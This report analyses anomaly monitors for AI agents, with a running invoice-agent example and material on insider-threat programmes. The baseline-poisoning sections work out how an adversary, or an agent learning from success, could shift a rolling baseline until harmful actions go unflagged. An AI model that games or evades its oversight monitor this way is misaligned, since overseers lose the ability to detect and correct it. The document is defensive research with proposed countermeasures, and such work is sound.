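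In five of the six datasets, no program or file involved in an attack got into the pool. In the sixth, 12 of the 1,504 entries were part of an attack. The logs for that dataset did not record programs starting other programs, so suspicion could not spread properly. The safeguard may also have a gap, because Ying and colleagues describe training the network on the window's data, not just on the pool. The network might therefore learn from an attack that happens in the same 15 minutes as something new and harmless.

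METANOIA therefore assumes that new behaviour is harmless if it has no strong link to the outside world. That suits a computer attacked over the network, but not the invoice agents, because each of their sessions begins with an email from outside. Suspicion falls by 5% a step, so it stays above 0.5 for 13 steps. Almost everything the agents learned, including the tax-code check, would be too suspicious to add to the pool. Harmful behaviour learned from the company's own files, however, could look safe.

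### Accepting whatever is frequent

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) introduces AnDri, an anomaly detector developed for measurements such as rainfall and road traffic. AnDri stores several normal patterns instead of one average. A pattern is active if it has been common enough recently, and AnDri scores new data by their distance from the nearest active pattern. It keeps inactive patterns in case they return.

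This works well for recurring drift. The month-end rush could have its own pattern, which would become inactive for the rest of the month instead of widening the baseline. Separate patterns also help when two kinds of session occur together. When the invoice company combined its 6-call and 12-call sessions into one baseline, the monitor raised no alarm below 20 calls. With a separate pattern for each and the same threshold of 3, it would raise an alarm at 17.

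If no active pattern fits the recent data, AnDri groups stretches of data that are similar and close together in time. A group becomes a new normal pattern if it differs enough from the existing ones and is large enough, by default 1% of the data. Until then, AnDri gives the new behaviour the highest possible anomaly score. It can also wait for later data before deciding whether behaviour is anomalous, which prevents some false alarms at the start of a change. An invoice company could use that option only if it held the payments until AnDri decided.

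Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other methods that process data as they arrive. On four datasets that track a single measurement, including traffic on California highways and the load on cloud servers, AnDri had the highest AUROC, between 0.77 and 0.96. On two datasets that track many measurements, it tied with the best method or came close. Its F1 was much lower, between 0.24 and 0.52 across the six datasets, even with the best possible threshold for each.

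AnDri needs no labels, but it assumes that frequent behaviour is harmless. Park and colleagues acknowledge that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern. At one rainy weather station, a smaller minimum group size led AnDri to treat short spells of abnormal rain as normal. A larger minimum makes brief but harmless patterns look like anomalies.

How often learning agents do something is weak evidence that it is safe, because copies that share notes can all pick up the same bad habit. If a new pattern were added to the baseline once it appeared in 1% of a month's sessions, a habit that all 20 invoice agents showed in every session would reach that threshold in about seven hours.

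### Choosing how fast to update

A company that uses exponential forgetting has to choose a value for a. The table compares three values for the invoice company, under the same assumptions as the lag calculation and with a threshold of 3. The last two columns show what happens if every session suddenly jumps from 6 calls to 12.

| a | Fastest steady drift that raises no alarm | Total drift in 90 days | Days of alarms after the jump | False alarms after the jump |
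|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 a day | 2.7 | 29 | 193,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 a day | 13.5 | 6 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 a day | 54 | 2 | 13,000 |

Slow updating limits how far behaviour can creep without raising an alarm, but it produces more false alarms than anyone could review. Fast updating stops alarms sooner, whether they are false or true. If the six extra calls had copied supplier records to an outside address, the alarms would still have stopped after six days with a = 0.05. The reviewer would have had to recognise the problem among 40,000 alarms in that time.

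Waiting too long also makes a detector harder to repair. In Han and colleagues' test on the supercomputer logs, updating the detector in the first period gave an F1 of about 0.65 in the third, while updating it in the second instead gave less than 0.45. They suggest that the drift had grown by then, and recommend checking for a shift at suspicious moments, such as after a system update, as well as on a schedule. UNICORN, another intrusion detector, adapts by gradually forgetting old behaviour, but Ying and colleagues object that this loses important information.

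How quickly the baseline should update also depends on the feature. An average count of tool calls can update fairly quickly without absorbing rare attacks, because two harmful sessions among 200,000 hardly change it. It is much more likely to absorb a harmful habit that many copies of the agent share. A single payment can put a fraudster's account on a list of familiar bank accounts, so the company would do better to add an account only after someone has confirmed it with the supplier. An agent or attacker can exploit either kind of update by deliberately shifting its behaviour.

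A monitor can also use a short and a long window at once, as the AEBA draft requires. A 90-day window lags 45.5 days behind current behaviour, so a drift of 0.14 standard deviations a day would produce a gap of 6.4 standard deviations and trigger an alarm. But a drift of 0.06 a day would produce a gap of only 2.7 and could continue indefinitely without triggering one.

Michel and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a feature's stability on both its change from one period to the next and its total distance from where it started, so that slow drift in one direction cannot pass for stability. They use the score to choose features for an attack detector, not to raise alarms, but a monitor could make the same comparison. A drift of 0.06 standard deviations a day would pass 3 standard deviations from January's baseline on day 51. Many useful changes would also pass that threshold, and the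 January baseline would keep flagging them every day. It would therefore work better as part of a regular review of the agents' averages than as a source of alarms about individual sessions.

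## How far an agent can move its own baseline

A monitor computes a rolling baseline from the agent's own sessions, so anything that changes those sessions also changes the standard for judging them. In baseline poisoning, the monitor keeps adding behaviour it classes as normal to the baseline, until it classes harmful behaviour as normal too. Sharif lists this among the threats that the AEBA draft should counter, and describes an adversary who shifts the baseline through many events that each deviate only slightly from it.

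The adversary can shift an agent's behaviour without access to its software. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes outsiders who gradually feed biased wording to a public-facing agent or corrupt the feedback it learns from. Ordinary events, such as a product launch, can shift an agent's behaviour in a similar way. At the invoice company, the outsiders would be suppliers, since the length of their invoices affects how many calls the agents make.

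A security team can't rule out such movement without giving up the rolling baseline, but it can calculate how far the movement could go.

### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives limits for one of the simplest kinds of monitor. The monitor represents each event as a point, takes the average of its stored points as the centre of normal behaviour, and flags any new point more than a distance r from the centre. It adds the points it accepts to the average. Kloft and Laskov assume that an adversary can add points but can't change or delete anyone else's. They also assume that the adversary knows the method, the data and the current centre, because a security tool shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret.

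The displacement D measures the adversary's progress. It is the distance the centre has moved towards the adversary's target, divided by r, the distance from the centre that the monitor accepts. For the invoice monitor, the centre starts at 6 calls and r is 3 standard deviations, or 4.5 calls, so the monitor accepts up to 10.5 calls. At D = 1, the centre reaches 10.5 calls and the limit reaches 15, which lets through the harmful 15-call session that January's baseline would have caught. At D = 3, the centre is at 19.5 calls and the limit is at 24.

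If the monitor keeps all its data, each new point has less influence than the one before. The monitor starts with n points, so the adversary's i-th point is one of n + i. An accepted point lies within r of the centre, so it moves the centre by at most 1/(n + i) of a radius. Adding up these steps gives an upper limit, where ln is the natural logarithm:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The number of points the adversary needs to reach a given D therefore grows exponentially with D. But a monitor that keeps all its past data also adapts more and more slowly to changes the company wants, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

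With a fixed window of n points, each new point always has a weight of 1/n. An adversary who supplies all the new data can then reach:

D = i/n

This holds exactly if the monitor subtracts the average of the old points whenever a new one arrives, and on average if it discards an old point at random. Subtracting the average is the same as exponential forgetting with a = 1/n. If a = 0.05, D can grow by 0.05 radii (0.15 standard deviations) per update, which is the limit for creeping drift from the previous section.

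Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point most similar to the new one, to keep the window varied. In simulations, D still grew linearly, and it grew faster when each point had more features. With many features, this rule was even less secure than subtracting the average. It would probably be a poor choice for a monitor that uses embeddings, which often consist of hundreds of numbers.

An adversary who supplies only part of the data is in a much weaker position. Let v be the adversary's share, and suppose the rest of the data are harmless and still centred on the original average. The average effect of one update is:

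D' = D + [v − (1 − v)D] / n

The adversary's points push the centre outwards by v/n. The harmless points pull it back, and the pull gets stronger as D grows. The two balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds:

D = v / (1 − v)

The centre moves no further on average, however long the adversary continues. The table shows what it takes to reach three displacements if n is 1,000. The two middle columns assume the adversary supplies all the new data.

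| D | Points needed if the monitor keeps all data | Points needed with a fixed window | Smallest share of the data that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Keeping all the data makes it very hard for an adversary to move the baseline far, but hardly affects small shifts. Limiting the adversary's share of the data works against shifts of any size, provided the limit holds.

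### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the bounds on 2,950 harmless web server requests, recorded at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST, and 69 attacks from 20 classes. The monitor compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

Kloft and Laskov first tested an adversary who controlled all the new data against a monitor that held 250 training points and replaced the most similar old point each time it added a new one. The monitor accepted each of 20 attacks, one from each class, after the adversary had added points equal to at most 35% of the original 250. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n. They attributed the difference to the approximations needed to turn an ideal point into a valid web request.

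So few points were enough because the attacks already resembled normal traffic. In a larger training set, the typical attack in each class lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the limit. By the formula, an adversary would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get such attacks accepted. Kloft and Laskov simulated the whole process for one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%. The attack succeeded when the adversary supplied 16% of the data and failed at 14%.

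The agreement is close, but it covers only one attack. The test also shows that a real adversary may need a displacement much smaller than 3. The displacement needed depends on how far the harmful behaviour lies from normal, and the bank-change fraud lies very close to it. The monitor already accepts that fraud, so the fraudster has no reason to poison the baseline.

### When the agent supplies the data

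Kloft and Laskov studied web servers, so applying their bounds to AI agents is an inference. The main difference is who supplies the data. A popular website gets requests from many people, and an adversary would have to send very many to supply 15% of the data. But if each invoice agent has its own baseline, as AWS recommends, the agent supplies 100% of the data. Then v = 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no upper limit.

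The only remaining limit is the speed limit i/n. Each invoice agent completes about 10,000 sessions a month, so its baseline could reach D = 3 in nine days with a window of 1,000 sessions, or in three months with a window of 10,000. These are worst cases, in which every session lies at the edge of what the monitor accepts and pushes in the same direction. An agent that is just learning its job will usually move its baseline much more slowly, because some of its changes cancel out.

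The company could instead pool the sessions of all 20 copies into one baseline. Each copy would then supply 5% of the data, so the ceiling would be about 0.05 if only one copy changed. The ceiling would rise quickly as more copies changed in the same way.

| Copies that change alike | Share of the data | Ceiling on D | Most calls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.33 | 12 |
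| 10 | 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 24 |
| 20 | 100% | None | No limit |

Copies of one agent are unusually likely to change in the same way because they run on the same language model, use the same tools, and may read each other's notes. If one copy writes a bad note and the other 19 follow it, no unaffected sessions remain to keep the baseline from moving. The number of agents can therefore greatly overstate how much pooling protects the baseline. For the same reason, a supplier that sends 5% of the invoices is limited to moving the baseline by about 0.05 only as long as its invoices don't affect how the agents treat other suppliers' invoices.

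Legitimate learning breaks the other assumption, that the harmless data stay centred on their original average. If the other 19 copies start checking tax codes, that average shifts, and the formula no longer measures the distance from January's behaviour.

Kloft and Laskov also kept the radius fixed, but the invoice company's monitor recomputes the standard deviation as well as the average. This makes a large difference. Suppose 10% of sessions lie a large distance u from the rest. They move the average by 0.1u, leaving them 0.9u away from it, but they also raise the standard deviation to about 0.3u. Their deviation score is therefore about 0.9u / 0.3u = 3 however large u becomes, so the monitor never flags them.

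With a threshold of 3, the ceiling disappears when two of the 20 copies change in the same way. Even one copy could raise the limit to 12.4 calls, instead of 10.7 with a fixed standard deviation. The company can avoid this by fixing the standard deviation, or by using medians to measure the centre and spread, since medians barely change when a tenth of the data does. The AEBA baseline already records the median event rate, so a monitor that follows the draft would have part of what this method requires.

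### Detectors that resisted poisoning

Some retrained detectors have proved much harder to move. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied a neural network that monitors industrial equipment. It compresses recent sensor readings, reconstructs them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the readings. It periodically retrains on recent data that raised no alarm.

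The adversary in the study controls a sensor. A false reading can make a full water tank look almost empty, so the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed the adversary knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. They counted a poisoning attempt as a success only if the detector accepted the attack and didn't start flagging harmless data.

The researchers used records from a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The detector resisted all ten of the relevant attacks at full size. When they made the attacks smaller, four succeeded at first. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning in three of these. The fourth was so small that the detector accepted it without any poisoning, but halving the threshold stopped it.

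Physics probably explains much of this. The water level in a tank depends on its inflow and on which pumps are running and which valves are open, so a false level contradicts the other readings. A detector that has shifted far enough to accept the contradiction may start to reject true readings. Kravchik and Shabtai also suggest that their network had too few parameters to learn an exception for one attack without changing its response to normal data. Most of the attacks also used readings well outside the training range.

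Later research by the same group weakened the result. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes seven attacks on water levels at the same plant, this time simulated on normal data. All seven succeeded when the detector examined readings in sequences of two, and six succeeded when the sequences had at least ten. Physical constraints evidently make poisoning harder but don't reliably prevent it.

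A lower threshold forced the adversary to add more data and made some attacks impossible. For this plant, the researchers found they could lower the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also helped, and reduced the detector's F1 score by only about 2%.

An agent's trace has few constraints like those in a water tank. No physical law connects the number of calls in a session to the size of the payment, so an agent can change one without making the other look wrong. But some of the invoice company's records do constrain the agents. The purchasing department writes the purchase orders, and the bank keeps its own account of each payment. If the monitor compares an agent's trace with these records, which the agent can't edit, a change in the agent's habits won't make a mismatch look normal unless the monitor also learns to accept mismatches.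 The comparison would serve the same purpose as the extra sensors at the water plant.

### Selection without a plan

The bounds hold whether or not anyone intends to move the baseline. An agent could move it deliberately if it knew about the monitor and had a goal that the monitor obstructed. But a much simpler process can have a similar effect. If the monitor blocks the actions it flags, those actions fail, and an agent that learns from success will tend to repeat the actions that the monitor doesn't flag.

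Suppose the invoice agents can handle an unclear freight charge by asking the supplier, which takes extra calls, or by paying without asking. The monitor flags half the sessions with extra calls and holds their payments, so only 45% of payments are on time when the agents ask, compared with 90% when they don't. At the start, the agents ask nine times out of ten.

If each round of learning multiplies a method's share in proportion to its success, the odds of paying without asking double every round, from 1:9 to 2:9 and then 4:9. After five rounds the agents pay without asking in 78% of cases, and after ten in 99%. This shift doesn't require any agent to know that the monitor exists. As fewer sessions have extra calls, the rolling baseline narrows around the shorter sessions, and asking the supplier looks even more unusual.

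*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how learning systems come to benefit from changing their own inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict instead of learning to predict them better.

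In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers wanted a short-sighted learner, so they set it to count only the current reward. It should therefore defect, and ordinary versions did.

The behaviour changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them was set to value the next round, but those that happened to cooperate ended up in better situations, scored well and were copied. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes led to cooperation without any copying. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time,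 because its current choice usually matched its last one and it credited cooperation with the rewards that followed.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would influence users. It therefore shows what selection can do when that influence exists, but not how strong the influence is in practice.

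A rolling baseline has the same structure as the game, because past behaviour sets the baseline and the baseline affects which actions succeed now. If the invoice company copied the notes of its most productive agents to the others, it would add a selection step much like the one in the experiment. Krueger and colleagues did not test a security monitor, so we don't know how strong the effect would be at such a company.

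A more recent paper gives a way to calculate it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes how a model's traits change in training. For a trait that belongs to the output itself, such as whether a session includes a question to the supplier, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

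Here, s is the amount of the trait in an output and w is the factor by which training changes that output's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. In the freight example, the first round multiplies the share of sessions without a question by 1.82 and the share of the others by 0.91. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.82 − 0.1 = 0.082, so the share of sessions without a question rises from 10% to 18.2%.

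Training can spread a trait even if the reward doesn't measure it, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. In a small artificial example with 512 prompts, the reward depended only on quality, but a trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The equation closely tracked how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model during training. Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring traits outside the reward throughout training. The company could compare how often the invoice agents question a charge before and after each round of learning, even if the monitor raises no alerts.

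Keeping detection thresholds secret gives little protection against this kind of selection. The AEBA draft forbids telling agents the thresholds and recommends making them partly random, which should make deliberate poisoning harder. But selection depends only on which actions succeed, and the agent learns that from its ordinary work.

Reducing the delays caused by false alarms should help more. If reviewers released harmless payments fast enough that 85% of the sessions in which an agent asked a question ended in an on-time payment, the agents would pay without asking in only 16% of cases after ten rounds, instead of 99%. The company could also leave delays caused by the monitor out of the results that the agents learn from.

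Krueger and colleagues tested another remedy, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's influence benefits a different learner. It worked well in the simple games but not in the simulated news service. It would probably do little at the invoice company, since copies with a shared baseline already influence one another's alarms.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

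The ceiling of v/(1 − v) assumes that the monitor accepts all harmless data. But as the centre moves, some harmless points fall outside the limit and no longer pull the centre back. The adversary's share of the accepted data then grows, and the centre can move faster. Kloft and Laskov's main defence is to stop updating the baseline if too many harmless points raise alarms.

Under their rule, the monitor restores a safe baseline and temporarily stops updating if the false-positive rate exceeds a chosen value f. The ceiling becomes:

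D = [v + f(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − f)]

With v = 5% and f = 0.5%, this is 0.058, only slightly above the original 0.053. In their web traffic, 0.5% was reasonable for f because small amounts of poisoning did not trigger the rule. They suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-positive rate before using the data to update the baseline.

The invoice company could measure this rate easily, because harmful sessions are so rare that the share of all sessions that raise an alarm is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The rule would work less well if each agent had its own baseline, because an agent's ordinary sessions can move with its baseline and never raise more alarms. At v = 1 the new formula has no ceiling either.

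Legitimate learning also triggers the rule. If tool calls at the invoice company rose by 18%, as they did in Li and Zhu's banking audit, the false-positive rate would rise to about 1.2%, more than twice the limit of 0.5%. The monitor would stop updating just when its baseline had gone out of date. A reviewer would then have to decide whether to accept the change, so the rule is more useful for identifying when a decision is needed than for making it.

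### AEBA's two windows

The AEBA draft requires the monitor to score behaviour against both a short and a long baseline window, and recommends 24 hours and 90 days for them. A significant difference between the two baselines is itself a warning sign, but the draft doesn't define "significant".

A 90-day average that includes today lags steady drift by 44.5 days, one day less than an average that ends yesterday. If the monitor raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations, the fastest steady drift it would miss is 3 / 44.5, or about 0.067 standard deviations a day. At that speed, behaviour would move 24.6 standard deviations in a year, enough to take the invoice agents from 6 calls a session to 43.

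The 24-hour baseline adds almost no protection against slow drift. It lags the agent's behaviour by only half a day, so the behaviour could move by up to 6 standard deviations a day before the gap between the two reached 3. This baseline is meant to show the agent's current behaviour, for spotting sudden changes and for comparison with the long-term average.

The company could make the comparison between the two much stricter. A threshold of 3 standard deviations suits single sessions, which vary a lot, but a daily average varies much less because it covers nearly 7,000 sessions. An alarm at a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would limit steady drift to 0.011 standard deviations a day, or 4.1 a year. That would still allow sessions to double in length, and the month-end rush might trip the alarm every month.

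Kravchik and colleagues found some support for combining detectors with different time spans. In a simulated attack on artificial signals, the adversary needed 8 blocks of false data to defeat a detector that examined short sequences and 5 to defeat one that examined longer sequences. When either detector could raise the alarm, the adversary needed 62. The detectors differed in the length of the sequences they examined, not in how far back their training data went, so the result is only indirect evidence for AEBA's design.

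### A frozen baseline

A frozen baseline limits the total movement. If the company keeps January's baseline and raises an alarm when average behaviour is 3 standard deviations away from it, the average session can grow by 4.5 calls before the alarm goes off, however fast or slow the growth. The table compares this with the rolling windows, in standard deviations, under the simplifying assumptions of the earlier lag calculation.

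| Baseline | Fastest steady drift with no alarm for a year, per day | Total drift in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour average | 6 | 2,190 |
| 90-day average | 0.067 | 24.6 |
| Frozen, but replaced every quarter | 0.033 | 12 |
| Frozen for the whole year | 0.008 | 3 |

The third row describes a likely compromise. A frozen baseline goes out of date, so a team may replace it every quarter. If the replacement is automatic, behaviour can move almost 3 standard deviations each quarter without an alarm, and the baseline is in effect a rolling one that updates in steps. Total movement stays limited only if the team also keeps the original baseline, or if someone examines what has changed before each replacement.

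A monitor with a frozen baseline keeps flagging legitimate learning. When half the sessions average 12 calls because of the tax-code tool, a monitor using January's baseline would flag about 84,000 sessions a month, far more than anyone could review.

If the team uses the frozen baseline only to review the agents' averages, and uses the rolling baseline for alarms about single sessions, it makes one decision about the tax-code tool instead of thousands. The AEBA draft also recommends comparing an agent with a peer group. Poisoning one agent's baseline doesn't affect that comparison, although copies that learn the same thing would weaken it too.

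A frozen baseline preserves whatever was in the data at the start. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect harmful behaviour that has always been within the baseline. If the invoice agents were already paying a fraudster in January, those payments would count as normal for as long as the company kept the frozen baseline.

The company can also let the baseline move but keep a fixed set of old sessions, some harmless and some harmful. Before adopting a new baseline, the team would score these sessions and check that the monitor still flags the harmful ones. This tests directly for the result of poisoning, whatever caused it. For example, a stored 15-call harmful session would have revealed the problem as soon as the company recomputed its baseline for the tax-code tool. The check covers only the kinds of harm in the set, and only those that the monitor could detect under the original baseline.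 The monitor would miss a stored example of the bank-change fraud under either baseline.

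## Peer comparison and human review in insider-threat programmes

An agent that shifts its own baseline doesn't automatically change how other agents behave, so a monitor can also compare it with them. Security teams that watch for misuse by staff already do this with people. Employees learn, change jobs and gain permissions, and the team has to decide which changes matter. It compares employees with colleagues in the same role, checks personnel records, and has an analyst review the cases that still look odd.

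*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to an organisation's critical assets to use that access in a way that could harm the organisation, deliberately or accidentally. CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, produced the guide and has collected more than 3,000 cases since 2001.

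### The American rules

In October 2011, President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587*, which requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to have a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. The order also created a task force to write binding minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The White House issued these in November 2012 as the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*.

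The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet 26 standards for insider-threat programmes and draws on reviews of more than 97 departments and agencies. Agencies have a lot of freedom in how they comply. In a small agency, people from different offices can meet and compare paper files, while larger agencies use software to combine the records.

### An employee changes department

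Suppose Ruth, an analyst with a security clearance, moves from an agency's budget office to a team that audits contracts. In the budget office she opened about 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. In her first week as an auditor she opens 80 a day, many of them classified. Her deviation score, measured against her own past, is (80 − 20) / 5 = 12.

The agency's software has recorded this in detail. On classified networks, it must be able to log keystrokes, capture screens, copy files, and store the full content of emails and chats. It must also let the security team define triggers, and Ruth's file count sets one off.

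An analyst then checks the personnel records. The standards require agency heads to give the programme regular access to these records. The National Insider Threat Task Force notes that a job title, supervisor or start date may explain conduct that seemed anomalous. Ruth's transfer record shows that her new job began on the day her file count rose. The transfer explains the timing but doesn't show that 80 files a day is reasonable for an auditor.

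The analyst needs to compare Ruth with her new colleagues, the other auditors, who open 75 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Ruth opens 80, so her score against them is (80 − 75) / 15 = 0.33. Gardner and colleagues suggest defining peers by job title, department or office. If the staff directory still listed Ruth under the budget office, the software would compare her with the wrong people and the alarms would continue.

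Ruth may also still have access to the budget files. According to Gardner and colleagues, organisations often give people access for a new job without removing the access they needed for the old one. If Ruth downloads next year's draft budget in April, the download looks normal against her own history, but peer comparison flags it because no other auditor does this. The agency would do better to remove the old access, unless Ruth still has duties in the budget office.

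Many agencies send such an alarm to a "hub", a central team that combines information from security, personnel and computer staff. The hub first checks whether the alarm is accurate and what else was going on. Ruth's former manager might confirm that she was finishing a handover. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the hub can open an inquiry and eventually refer the matter to investigators, including the FBI. The hub has to document each case and how it responded. Many hubs also ask investigators how cases ended, to help improve detection.

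Several rules protect Ruth. She has signed an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and a banner on her screen repeats the warning. The agency must restrict who can see the results and have written procedures that protect her privacy and civil liberties. Some agencies also have supervisors or outside staff check what the analysts look at.

Executive Order 13587 also forbids using the programme to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. But an employee who collects evidence of fraud for an inspector general may open many files outside their usual work, just as a thief would. The task force's list of useful personnel data includes mental health records and complaints of discrimination, so an employee who makes such a complaint may add to the file that analysts consult.

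### When a whole role changes

Peer comparison is most useful when everyone in a role changes together. Suppose a person's activity on a given day is:

x = b + c + e

Here b is the person's usual level, c is a change that everyone in the role shares, and e is a change in that person alone. Comparing the person with their own past gives c + e, so a shared change raises an alarm for everyone in the role. Comparing them with colleagues on the same day removes c but leaves any lasting difference between them. Subtracting the colleagues' average change from the person's own change leaves only e.

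The table applies these comparisons to an auditor who usually opens 100 files a day in a team whose other members average 75.

| What happens | Difference from own past | Difference from colleagues today | Own change minus colleagues' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new filing system adds 50 files a day for everyone | +50 | +25 | 0 |
| Only this auditor copies 50 extra files | +50 | +75 | +50 |
| The whole team copies 50 extra files to sell | +50 | +25 | 0 |

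The last method correctly flags the lone thief but not the new filing system. However, the filing system and the dishonest team produce identical numbers, so none of these comparisons can distinguish a harmless shared change from a harmful one.

In one case from Gardner and colleagues' guide, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licences over more than five years, charging $800 to $1,600 for each. The guide uses the case to argue for dividing duties between people. The case also shows a weakness of peer comparison, because a clerk who issued false licences would have looked fairly ordinary next to colleagues who did the same.

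A personal baseline can fail just as badly. A senior financial analyst at another organisation came in every Sunday and downloaded the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants to a flash drive. Over two years he took more than two million records and sold them in batches for $500 each. After a few months, Sunday downloads would have been part of his baseline. A comparison with other analysts would probably have exposed him. Human review did not, because the organisation noticed his odd hours but thought he was hardworking.

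### Small groups and roles of one

Some people have no peers. An agency may have only one database administrator, whose deviation from a group of one is always zero. With a group of two, the software can detect that they differ but not which of them has changed.

Slightly larger groups have a less obvious problem. Suppose a group has n members, and one of them moves a distance u away from the others, who all behave identically. The average moves by u/n, so the person is u(n − 1)/n away from it. The standard deviation is u√(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other gives the deviation score:

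√(n − 1)

The distance u cancels out, so in a group of ten the score is 3 however many files the person copies. No other pattern of behaviour can give one member a higher score. A monitor that raises an alarm only above 3 would therefore never flag anyone in such a group. To be able to flag someone, it needs either a group of at least 11 people or a calculation that leaves the person being scored out of the average and standard deviation.

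The organisation could also widen the group, for example by comparing the administrator with the whole computer department. Gardner and colleagues recommend baselines for departments or other subunits where individual ones aren't feasible, but they warn that a single baseline for everyone can hide worrying behaviour. A wide group will usually produce false alarms too, because an administrator does many things that would be alarming in other staff. When only one person holds a role, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions may be more useful than peer comparison.

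### A test on a real company's data

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested these comparisons on about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company. Software on their computers recorded logins, file use, emails, printing and web browsing, which came to about 5.5 million actions a day.

An independent red team led by CERT created harmful behaviour for the researchers to look for. It based its scenarios on real cases and added harmful activity to the records of employees whose normal work fit the scenario. In the main scenario, three colleagues plotted over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers learned what had been added only after they had submitted their results.

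The team inserted harmful activity for 13 people on 98 user-days in September 2012 and for six people on 44 user-days in October, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. About 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days had harmful activity. This is rare by research standards, but about 80 times the rate of harmful sessions at the invoice company.

The table shows three of the September results. The first two rows use the same algorithm, which generates artificial user-days by drawing each feature separately and then learns to tell them from real ones. They differ only in how they scale the data. The third row is a detector designed to catch someone who recruits colleagues to steal. The last three columns show how many of the 98 harmful user-days were among the 50, 500 and 5,000 user-days ranked most suspicious.

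| Comparison | AUROC | Top 50 | Top 500 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the person's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| With everyone on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| With the profile of a ringleader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Comparing people with themselves is clearly the best method by AUROC, and Senator and colleagues also found it the best way to scale their data overall. But an analyst who could review only 500 user-days would find three harmful ones with it, 20 by comparing people with everyone else on the same day, and 43 with the ringleader detector. Finding the 72 would mean reviewing 5,000 user-days, which would take more than 400 hours at the rate of 12 an hour that Erbacher assumed for alarms.

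In October the ringleader detector placed six of the 44 harmful user-days in its top 50. It did well partly because the red team had inserted a plot like the ones it was designed to find. It ignored 33 of the harmful user-days because they didn't fit its assumptions.

The algorithm did less well when it compared people with a narrower peer group. In October, comparing people with their own other days gave an AUROC of 0.979 and placed 37 of the 44 harmful user-days in the top 5,000. Comparing them with a group of colleagues on the same day gave an AUROC of 0.914 and placed 29 there. The test favoured personal baselines, though, because the red team added harmful activity to a person's ordinary work, so the activity stood out from that person's other days. A harmless change of job like Ruth's would stand out in the same way.

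Senator and colleagues treated everything the red team had not inserted as legitimate, so flagging a real thief at the company would have counted as a false alarm. In a 2017 follow-up, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues accept that this prevented them from measuring the true precision or false-alarm rate.

The follow-up covered 16 months of data and 54 inserted cases based on 28 scenarios. Goldberg and colleagues combined the rankings of many detectors into one list without using labels. The combined list performed within 5% of the best single detector, which they could identify only afterwards. This is useful because a security team doesn't know in advance which kind of insider it will face. But every inserted case fitted into one calendar month, and CERT had found that about a third of known cases take longer. The test therefore didn't cover the slow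 changes that a rolling baseline is most likely to absorb.

CERT also offers fully synthetic data, in which software generates a company's employees, their computer logs and a few harmful insiders. Researchers can share this data without exposing anyone, and they know which records are harmful, so they can calculate precision exactly and compare detectors on the same data. They can't use it to determine a detector's precision at a real company, because the designers decide how common harmful insiders are and how much normal work varies. The realism of a simulated job change also depends on the rules that generate it.

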